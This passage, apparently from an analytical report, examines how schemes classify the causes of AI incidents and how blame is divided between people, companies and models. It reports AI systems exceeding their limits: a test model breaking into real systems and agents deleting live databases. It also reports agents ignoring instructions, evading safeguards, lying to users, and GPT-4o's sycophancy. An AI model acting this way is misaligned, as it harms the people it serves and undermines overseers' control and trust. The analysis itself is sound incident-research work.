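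The two schemes give different causes for both cases. Slattery and colleagues' coders ask whether a human or an AI system made the decision that led to harm. The car pulled over by itself and the agent deleted the volume by itself, so "AI" is a natural answer. Scott and Yampolskiy measure only how far people intended the failure. An AI system can't be the responsible party in their scheme, so a coder has to look for a person who should have foreseen the problem.

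The schemes also disagree about the timing of the Cruise failure. The rule that made the car pull over was dangerous from the day engineers wrote it, which makes it a design error in Scott and Yampolskiy's scheme. Yampolskiy's original grid would put the failure before deployment, because that is when the system acquired its dangerous property. The MIT scheme by Slattery and colleagues descends from that grid and kept the word "timing", but uses it to mean when the risk occurs. It would put the failure after deployment, because Cruise had put the car on the road long before the woman was under it.

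The choice of label can affect how people respond to a failure. Cruise needed both better monitoring on the road and a review of the cars' rules before deployment, but a regulator who saw the label "after deployment" might ask only for the monitoring, while one who saw "design" might ask only to read the rules.

Even within one scheme, the PocketOS codes depend on which facts a coder considers. The outcome could be coded as expected or unexpected, because the agent expected to delete a volume but not to lose the company's live data. The stage could be operation, when PocketOS left a powerful token in a file, or design, when its hosting company, Railway, created an interface that deleted data immediately. A coder who believes Railway's claim that narrower tokens existed will also think the deletion easier to prevent than one who believes Crane's claim that they didn't.

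The Cruise case is no easier to classify. A coder could reasonably answer "human" for the cause, since the car could only follow its rule. Someone who thought nobody could have imagined a pedestrian landing under the car that way might choose "accidental" over "negligent".

### When one cause isn't enough

Anthropic's test incidents are even harder to classify. A coder using the MIT scheme has to choose one entity. "Human" covers the open internet connection and the false statement in the prompt, but not Mythos 5's decision to continue after noting that the website's defences looked real. "AI" covers that decision but leaves out the open connection, without which there would have been no intrusion. "Other" is the most accurate answer, but it groups a well-documented case with cases that nobody understands. Slattery and colleagues put 21% of the risks they coded in that category, and acknowledge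 that assigning a risk to either people or AI simplifies how such risks arise.

The break-ins are also hard to classify by timing. Anthropic runs these tests before it releases a model, so the break-ins count as pre-deployment events even though the victims were real companies. Sidhu and colleagues' monitoring proposals have a similar gap, since they cover only systems already in use.

The scheme for agents handles these incidents much better, because it lets an investigator record a whole chain. For Mythos 5 it might look like this:

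| Type of factor | What happened |
|---|---|
| System | Anthropic released the version that had not trained on deliberately impossible tasks |
| Contextual | The network was open, the prompt denied it, and the task didn't say which systems were off limits |
| Cognitive: understanding | The model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real |
| Cognitive: decision | It went ahead even when it admitted there was a chance of attacking real systems |

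Each row suggests a different remedy, and nobody has to choose a single cause. But some of the most important errors still have no obvious place. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither watched the runs closely enough to stop them. The aviation scheme has levels for supervision and for the organisation, but Ezell and colleagues didn't carry these over as separate categories. An investigator who used only their three headings could explain the model's reasoning thoroughly and still miss that the runs weren't watched closely enough.

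Recording more causes also makes counting harder. Pittaras and McGregor's first 41 incidents had an average of 3.78 technical failure causes each. If a database lists three human causes and one model cause for an incident, the incident could count as one human failure, one AI failure, both, or three-quarters of a human failure. Any statistic about how often people are to blame depends on which of these counting rules is used.

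### How consistent are the labels?

The usual way to test a classification is to have two people code the same cases separately and compare their answers. Simple agreement can be misleading, because two coders who both favour one answer will often agree by luck. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 80 of 100 incident reports "human" and 20 "AI", and they agree on 74. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

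No such figure is available for the main schemes for classifying causes. Slattery and colleagues say that they haven't formally tested whether outsiders can use their categories reliably, and that having two people code each risk would have reduced errors. Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge that their codes are subjective but don't measure how much. Pittaras and McGregor sensibly planned to treat disagreement between annotators as a sign that an incident is hard to diagnose, but they don't report how often annotators disagreed. The closest measure they report is the annotators' confidence. Even expert annotators marked 51.3% of the labels as only "potential".

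Better-trained coders would help only so much, because the reports themselves often lack the necessary facts. Public databases rely heavily on news stories and voluntary submissions. According to Ezell and colleagues, they don't contain what an investigator most needs: logs of what the agent did, details of how its developer built it, and information about its tools. In one case Ezell and colleagues mention, annotators attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to distributional bias. With the developer's records, an investigator might have found a more specific cause, such as a flaw in the instructions given to the people who rated its answers. OpenAI's instructions to its labellers in 2019 had such a flaw, which outsiders know about because the researchers described it themselves.

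Logs also have to last until someone looks for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar policy, with an extension once an investigation starts. That is a reasonable compromise with privacy, but several faults in the table went unnoticed for longer than 30 days. Anthropic could find its January intrusion in August because it still had the transcripts of its own tests, but it might no longer have had a customer's transcripts by then.

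Even the dates of an incident can be ambiguous. The European Commission's draft form for reporting serious incidents includes the dates when an incident started, ended and was detected, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it doesn't define them. Anthropic deployed its fix for Claude's misrouted requests on September 4, 2025. It finished installing the fix on its own platforms and Google's cloud by September 16, and was still installing it on Amazon's when it published the postmortem. Any of these stages could count as the end of the incident.

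Counting incidents raises the same difficulty. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Anthropic's four incidents, for example, spanned seven runs. Waymo's trouble with school buses could count as one software fault or as 23 violations in Austin alone.

Sidhu and colleagues list other unsolved problems. Categories based on technology go out of date, and most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme from before 2017, when the transformer design behind today's language models appeared. GMF avoids this by letting annotators add labels as they go, but incidents coded before a label existed won't have it, which distorts any comparison over time. Sidhu and colleagues also ask how to adapt schemes written for future risks, such as the MIT one, to past events.

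The biggest gap they identify is the lack of standard rules for monitoring and reporting, without which even a perfect classification scheme would have few incidents to classify. Other dangerous industries systematically collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, but no widely used system does this for AI. Alexey Grigorev had a near miss on the evening he lost the DataTalks.Club database, when he noticed Claude creating about a hundred unwanted resources and stopped it. He described this publicly in his account of the deletion. If nothing else had gone wrong that evening, he would probably have had no reason to report it, and there was no obvious place to do so.

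## How often people are at fault, and who gets the blame

Many AI failures, and most near misses, never reach a database. Counts of who causes the reported failures seem to contradict each other. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) traced 83% of workplace incidents to a mismatch between the AI and what workers needed, and attributed 74% of these mismatches to developers. Yet in the AI Incident Database, which supplied their cases, 71% of incidents are labeled as caused mainly by the AI.

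### Mismatched tools at work

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues started with the 1,256 incidents in the database up to November 2025. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to read the reports and pick out incidents in which somebody used AI to do or manage a job. The model then matched these incidents with a list of 171 common computer tasks, such as gathering legal research. One incident could involve several tasks.

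| Stage | Incidents | Tasks in those incidents |
|---|---|---|
| In the database | 1,256 | |
| At work | 286 | |
| Matched to a task on the list | 214 | 482 |
| Mismatch judged to be a cause | 179 | 378 |
| Mismatch attributed to developers | | 293 |

The researchers asked 202 workers who knew these tasks well and 197 developers with AI experience what they wanted from AI. Both groups rated 12 pairs of opposite traits on a five-point scale. For example, they might rate whether a tool for drafting a legal case should be imaginative or practical, and whether it should be fast or explain its decisions.

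For each task in an incident, the researchers used GPT-5 to assess whether the AI had shown the opposite of each trait the worker needed, and whether the incident would have happened without that mismatch. They counted a mismatch as a cause if GPT-5 classified it as necessary for the incident and the surveyed workers did prefer the other trait. They attributed it to developers if the surveyed developers had preferred the harmful trait.

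A South African legal team used a tool called Legal Genius, which put non-existent case law into an urgent court filing. Lawyers in the survey wanted a practical tool for this kind of research, so the AI was too inventive for the task.

The 83% covers only the 214 incidents that matched a task on the list. The share for all 286 could be from 63% to 88%, depending on what happened in the other 72. The 74% is slightly puzzling, because 293 out of 378 is 77.5%.

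A bigger problem is that an incident could easily qualify. It needed only one unwanted trait in one task, and there were 12 pairs to check. If each pair had an independent 14% chance of producing a mismatch, about 84% of incidents would qualify. The most common mismatch, found in 58.8% of the mismatched tasks, was a "basic" AI when the worker needed a "precise" one. The instructions to GPT-5 defined basic as "fast and simple even if less perfect", which could describe almost any tool that gave a wrong answer.

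GPT-5 also had to judge causes from news stories. Two researchers checked its judgements on 100 incidents and agreed with them closely (a kappa of 0.90). But they saw GPT-5's answers first, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the incidents from scratch. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish causes as an experiment could, and that it doesn't rule out other causes.

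The figure for developers is even weaker, because the developers in the survey hadn't built the systems that failed. The survey measured their preferences, but the researchers treated these as evidence of what developers had "deliberately designed". An engineer who likes an imaginative drafting tool doesn't want it to invent court cases, and the people who made Legal Genius may have tried hard to prevent that.

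A few cases have better evidence. Amazon used an algorithm to manage its Flex delivery drivers and dismissed some of them mainly on measures of punctuality, which penalised drivers for traffic and bad weather. An engineer said that people inside Amazon considered the programme a great success whose benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage". This is evidence from inside the company about a choice it had made, which a survey of unrelated developers can't provide.

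The study's design also leaves little room for errors by users. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US court penalised two lawyers and their firm for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. The court blamed the users for a failure much like the one at Legal Genius. Both explanations can be right, because lawyers should check the cases they cite even though a tool shouldn't invent them.

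### Labels for people and machines

The largest current attempt to label causes is a tracker that applies the MIT scheme to the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that a language model has classified 1,600 incidents, of which about half were intentional and only 2% occurred before deployment.

The AI Incident Database published an earlier automatic classification of 988 incidents. It attributes 699 mainly to the AI, 281 mainly to people, and the other 8 to something else or an unclear cause. It labels 560 incidents unintentional and 416 intentional.

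These numbers are a poor measure of human error. The label "human" covers both badly chosen training sets and deliberate misuse. The same classification puts 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, most of them fraud, so many of the 281 human cases may be scams. The label "AI" covers harm from the system's own actions, whatever caused them, so it could easily include Grok's posts about Hitler.

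The share of incidents attributed to people rose every year from 2021 to 2025 (MIT AI Risk Initiative). This is probably because more criminals had begun to use fake videos and voices, and doesn't mean that developers were becoming more careless. The share involving fraud and manipulation also rose every year, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. In an older version of the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025.

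The tracker's team has begun to test the labels in a pilot, described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two experts classified ten incidents, first separately and then together. On causes, all eight language models in the test matched the experts' joint answers more often than the experts had matched each other. This is encouraging, but ten incidents are very few, and the test of causes used simple agreement, which can be high by chance. For example, one of the three questions about cause was timing, and 97% of incidents in the earlier classification occurred after deployment, so a model could do well on that question by giving the same answer every time.

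### Agents that did what nobody asked

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched X for posts with transcripts of conversations with AI, looking for systems that had acted against people's wishes. They collected more than 183,420 transcripts and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. None was catastrophic, but they included agents that ignored direct instructions, got around safeguards or lied to users.

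Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or operators intend. Their 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a much broader category that can include a single action against the user's intentions even if the agent hides nothing. The evidence also varies in strength. Nobody can alter a conversation shared through an official link, but a screenshot can be faked or leave out the instruction that explains the agent's behaviour.

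The study is still good evidence against the idea that agents misbehave only because people give them bad commands. If a user clearly forbids something and the agent does it anyway, the wording of the command isn't the problem. The cause may still be an earlier human error, such as a reward that favoured finishing the task above everything else, but a transcript can't show that.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the six months, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. But the number of posts doesn't measure how much people use agents. If use tripled over the same period, incidents would triple even with no change in the agents' behavior.

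The Loss of Control Observatory, a project with UK government funding that also relies on posts on X, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Eastern Eye (2026) put the year's total at more than 1,600, mostly from software developers who used AI in their work. Publicity may explain some of July's increase. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that month that their models had broken into real systems, which may have prompted more people to post their own stories.

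A single failure, such as the deletion at PocketOS, could count toward all of these totals. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues might count it as a mismatch, because the company needed an agent that was less quick to act. Someone applying the MIT scheme could name the AI as the cause, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues could count the deletion as an action against the user's intentions. The totals therefore don't estimate the same quantity, and subtracting one from another wouldn't show how often people are at fault.

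### What reaches the press

All these counts also depend on which failures become public. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that databases built from news stories favour incidents that are new, emotional or clearly harmful. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database, which covers all kinds of incidents, added 148 entries from May to July 2026. The Observatory collects only one kind, but found twice as many in July alone.

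Incidents in some countries can also go unrecorded for years if nobody searches the local press. In its spring 2026 review, for example, the AI Incident Database (2026) listed apparently fake videos of well-known people in Albania, Kosovo and Croatia, some going back to 2023.

Automatic collection finds more incidents but creates other problems, and can count a report about incidents as a new incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that lists about 14,783 incidents and hazards from the world's media. Under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), it logged the news of the Observatory's July record of 300 incidents as a separate incident.

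Selective reporting can make AI errors look more common than human errors when the opposite is true. Suppose AI agents are involved in 1,000 failures. In 800 the user gave a bad command, and in 200 the agent ignored a good one. People rarely advertise their own errors, so suppose they post about 1% of the first group and 10% of the second. The public would then see about 8 user errors and 20 agent errors.

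| | Failures | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| User gave a bad command | 800 | 8 |
| Agent ignored a good command | 200 | 20 |

Suppose disobedient agents cause 200 failures and other causes account for 800, and people post about 10% of the former and 1% of the latter. Disobedient agents would then account for 20% of the failures but 71% of the posts (20 of 28). Dividing each number of posts by its reporting rate would correct for this, but nobody knows the real rates. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when only some patients see a doctor. TIME reports that Simon Mylius, who worked on both the MIT labels and the study of scheming, is helping to adapt methods from disease surveillance to AI incidents.

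Popchanovska and colleagues note that lawsuits, settlements and public statements after a failure often become news, while engineering fixes and internal decisions usually don't. They used a language model to extract companies' responses from news articles, and a check of 375 extracted statements found 86.7% faithful to the source. Most of the others left out a qualification or the name of whoever made the claim. Such an omission could turn "the company blamed a user" into "a user caused the failure".

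### Amazon's outages

In March 2026, Amazon held what it called a "deep dive" meeting after a series of outages on its website and app. Nolan (2026) describes a dispute over the causes in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI, and that even in this case "the cause was unrelated to AI". It blamed a user error by an engineering team and said its systems had let the error do more damage than it should have.

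CNBC and the Financial Times, however, saw versions of internal documents that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, the reference to AI disappeared from the document before the meeting. A spokesperson told Fortune that the meeting was a regular weekly one.

A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had led to a similar disagreement. The Financial Times reported that the outage happened after engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes. Amazon called this a user error too.

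Amazon's statements and the documents may both be accurate, because a factor isn't necessarily the cause. Suppose an engineer asks an AI tool to change a setting and the tool gets one number wrong. The engineer approves the change without reading it, and the release system sends it to every server at once. Amazon could fairly say the engineer should have caught the error, even if an internal report correctly listed the AI-assisted change as a factor. Removing the reference to AI looks bad, but somebody may have thought the evidence for it was too weak. Amazon's quoted statement doesn't describe the error, so outsiders can't judge.

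A better test would compare outage rates for changes made with and without AI. If 10,000 AI-assisted changes caused six outages and 30,000 other changes also caused six, the AI-assisted changes would be three times as risky. That could be true even if an engineer had approved every one. The code-review company CodeRabbit looked at 470 sets of proposed changes to public software and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written by AI as in the others. CodeRabbit makes money from reviewing code, and its figure covers problems in the code rather than outages, so it doesn't settle what happened at Amazon.

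Amazon had a commercial reason to blame "user error" rather than Kiro, its own product. But the users were Amazon's engineers, so responsibility stays within the company. One Amazon engineer told Fortune that people had become so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". If that is common, unreviewed changes are a predictable result of how the company works, and managers share responsibility for them.

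### Where the investigation stops

Safety researchers have long objected to explanations like "user error". Sidney Dekker, co-author of *Behind Human Error*, argues that such a label marks the point where investigators stopped asking questions. In the imagined case above, an investigator who concluded only that the engineer approved a bad change wouldn't learn why the change looked safe, how many other changes the engineer had to approve that day, or why one approval could affect every server.

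Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for asking such questions. Popchanovska and colleagues explain that in her model, safety is a problem of control. Regulators set limits for companies, managers set limits for their staff, and operators control the machinery. Instructions go down this chain and information about what is happening comes back up. An accident happens when a limit is missing, when nobody enforces it, or when the information is wrong or late.

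Applied to the imagined outage, the model gives each level something to answer for:

| Level | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Release system | A limit on how many servers a new change can reach at first |
| Engineer | A check of the changed setting before approval |
| Management | Enough time for reviews, and a way to find out whether people do them |

Amazon's statement about March includes an explanation of this kind. If its systems let one error spread too far, they lacked a limit that Amazon could add even if its engineers remained just as prone to error. That explanation is more useful than the phrase "user error", which got more attention.

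Leveson's model also explains why a false denial can be dangerous. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can block or delay the information that regulators, courts and the public need. Information can be lost inside a company in the same way. If the deleted reference to AI was accurate, deleting it made the people at Amazon's meeting less likely to spot the trend the document described.

### Crumple zones and rogue agents

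Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person closest to an automated system's failure takes the blame despite having little control over the system. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

Whether it is fair to blame a person depends on how much control they had. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* could have looked up the cases before filing the brief, so it was fair to penalise them. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues describe a case in which an AI system made decisions about sending out technical staff and "the automation team was unable to turn off the bot". Blaming that team for the bot's decisions would be unfair. An engineer who can reject an AI tool's change, but has no time to read it, is somewhere in between.

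The 74% figure could itself create a moral crumple zone. The developers surveyed were engineers in non-managerial jobs, who often can't decide whether a product should put speed ahead of explanation. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that employers' priorities and economic pressure shape what developers build. But a manager who read only the 74% figure might retrain the programmers without changing their targets.

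Blaming the machine can also protect a company. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software like a person and obscures more important issues. A headline about a rogue agent makes the agent sound like an employee who ignored orders, so readers may not ask who gave it a password or connected it to the internet.

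*Fragments* (2026), a post on software engineer Martin Fowler's website, makes a better comparison. It likens the models that broke out of security tests that summer to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and faults the companies for having too few controls. A laboratory can't excuse a leak by saying that the virus was unusually infectious, but it does need to know how infectious the virus is to decide how secure the building has to be.

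The comparison with a laboratory is too generous to AI companies in one respect, because a laboratory may be studying a virus it found in nature, whereas an AI company trained the model that escaped. When Anthropic concluded that its models had behaved recklessly, it was also commenting on how it had trained them. Blaming the model is therefore a poor excuse for the company that made it, though it may be a fair defence for a customer who used the model as instructed.

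### What locating an error is good for

Dekker's objection is convincing against investigations that stop once they have blamed someone, but less convincing as a reason not to look for errors, because engineers need to know what to repair. At Knight Capital, a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Investigators who refused to call this an error might have missed the simplest remedy, having a second person check the installation. Finding the error also raised the question of why the firm had no such check.

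The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues adapted for AI agents combines the two approaches. Investigators record a pilot's skill-based error as one finding and continue investigating.

Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposed OECD form for reporting AI incidents that lists human error as a possible cause, along with overreliance and intentional misuse. The person filing the report marks each as a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can add failures in the data, the model or the wider system. A company in a hurry could still choose "human error" and leave the rest blank. A better form would require anyone who chooses "human error" to also explain what allowed the error to cause harm.

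Some failures have no single error behind them. Popchanovska and colleagues cite Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher whose method is to examine how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. An AI's plausible but wrong answer might get through review and publication even though each step works as intended. GPT-4o's flattery was partly a failure of this kind, because each change behind it had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI could still add a launch test for sycophancy without first deciding which change, or whose, was to blame.
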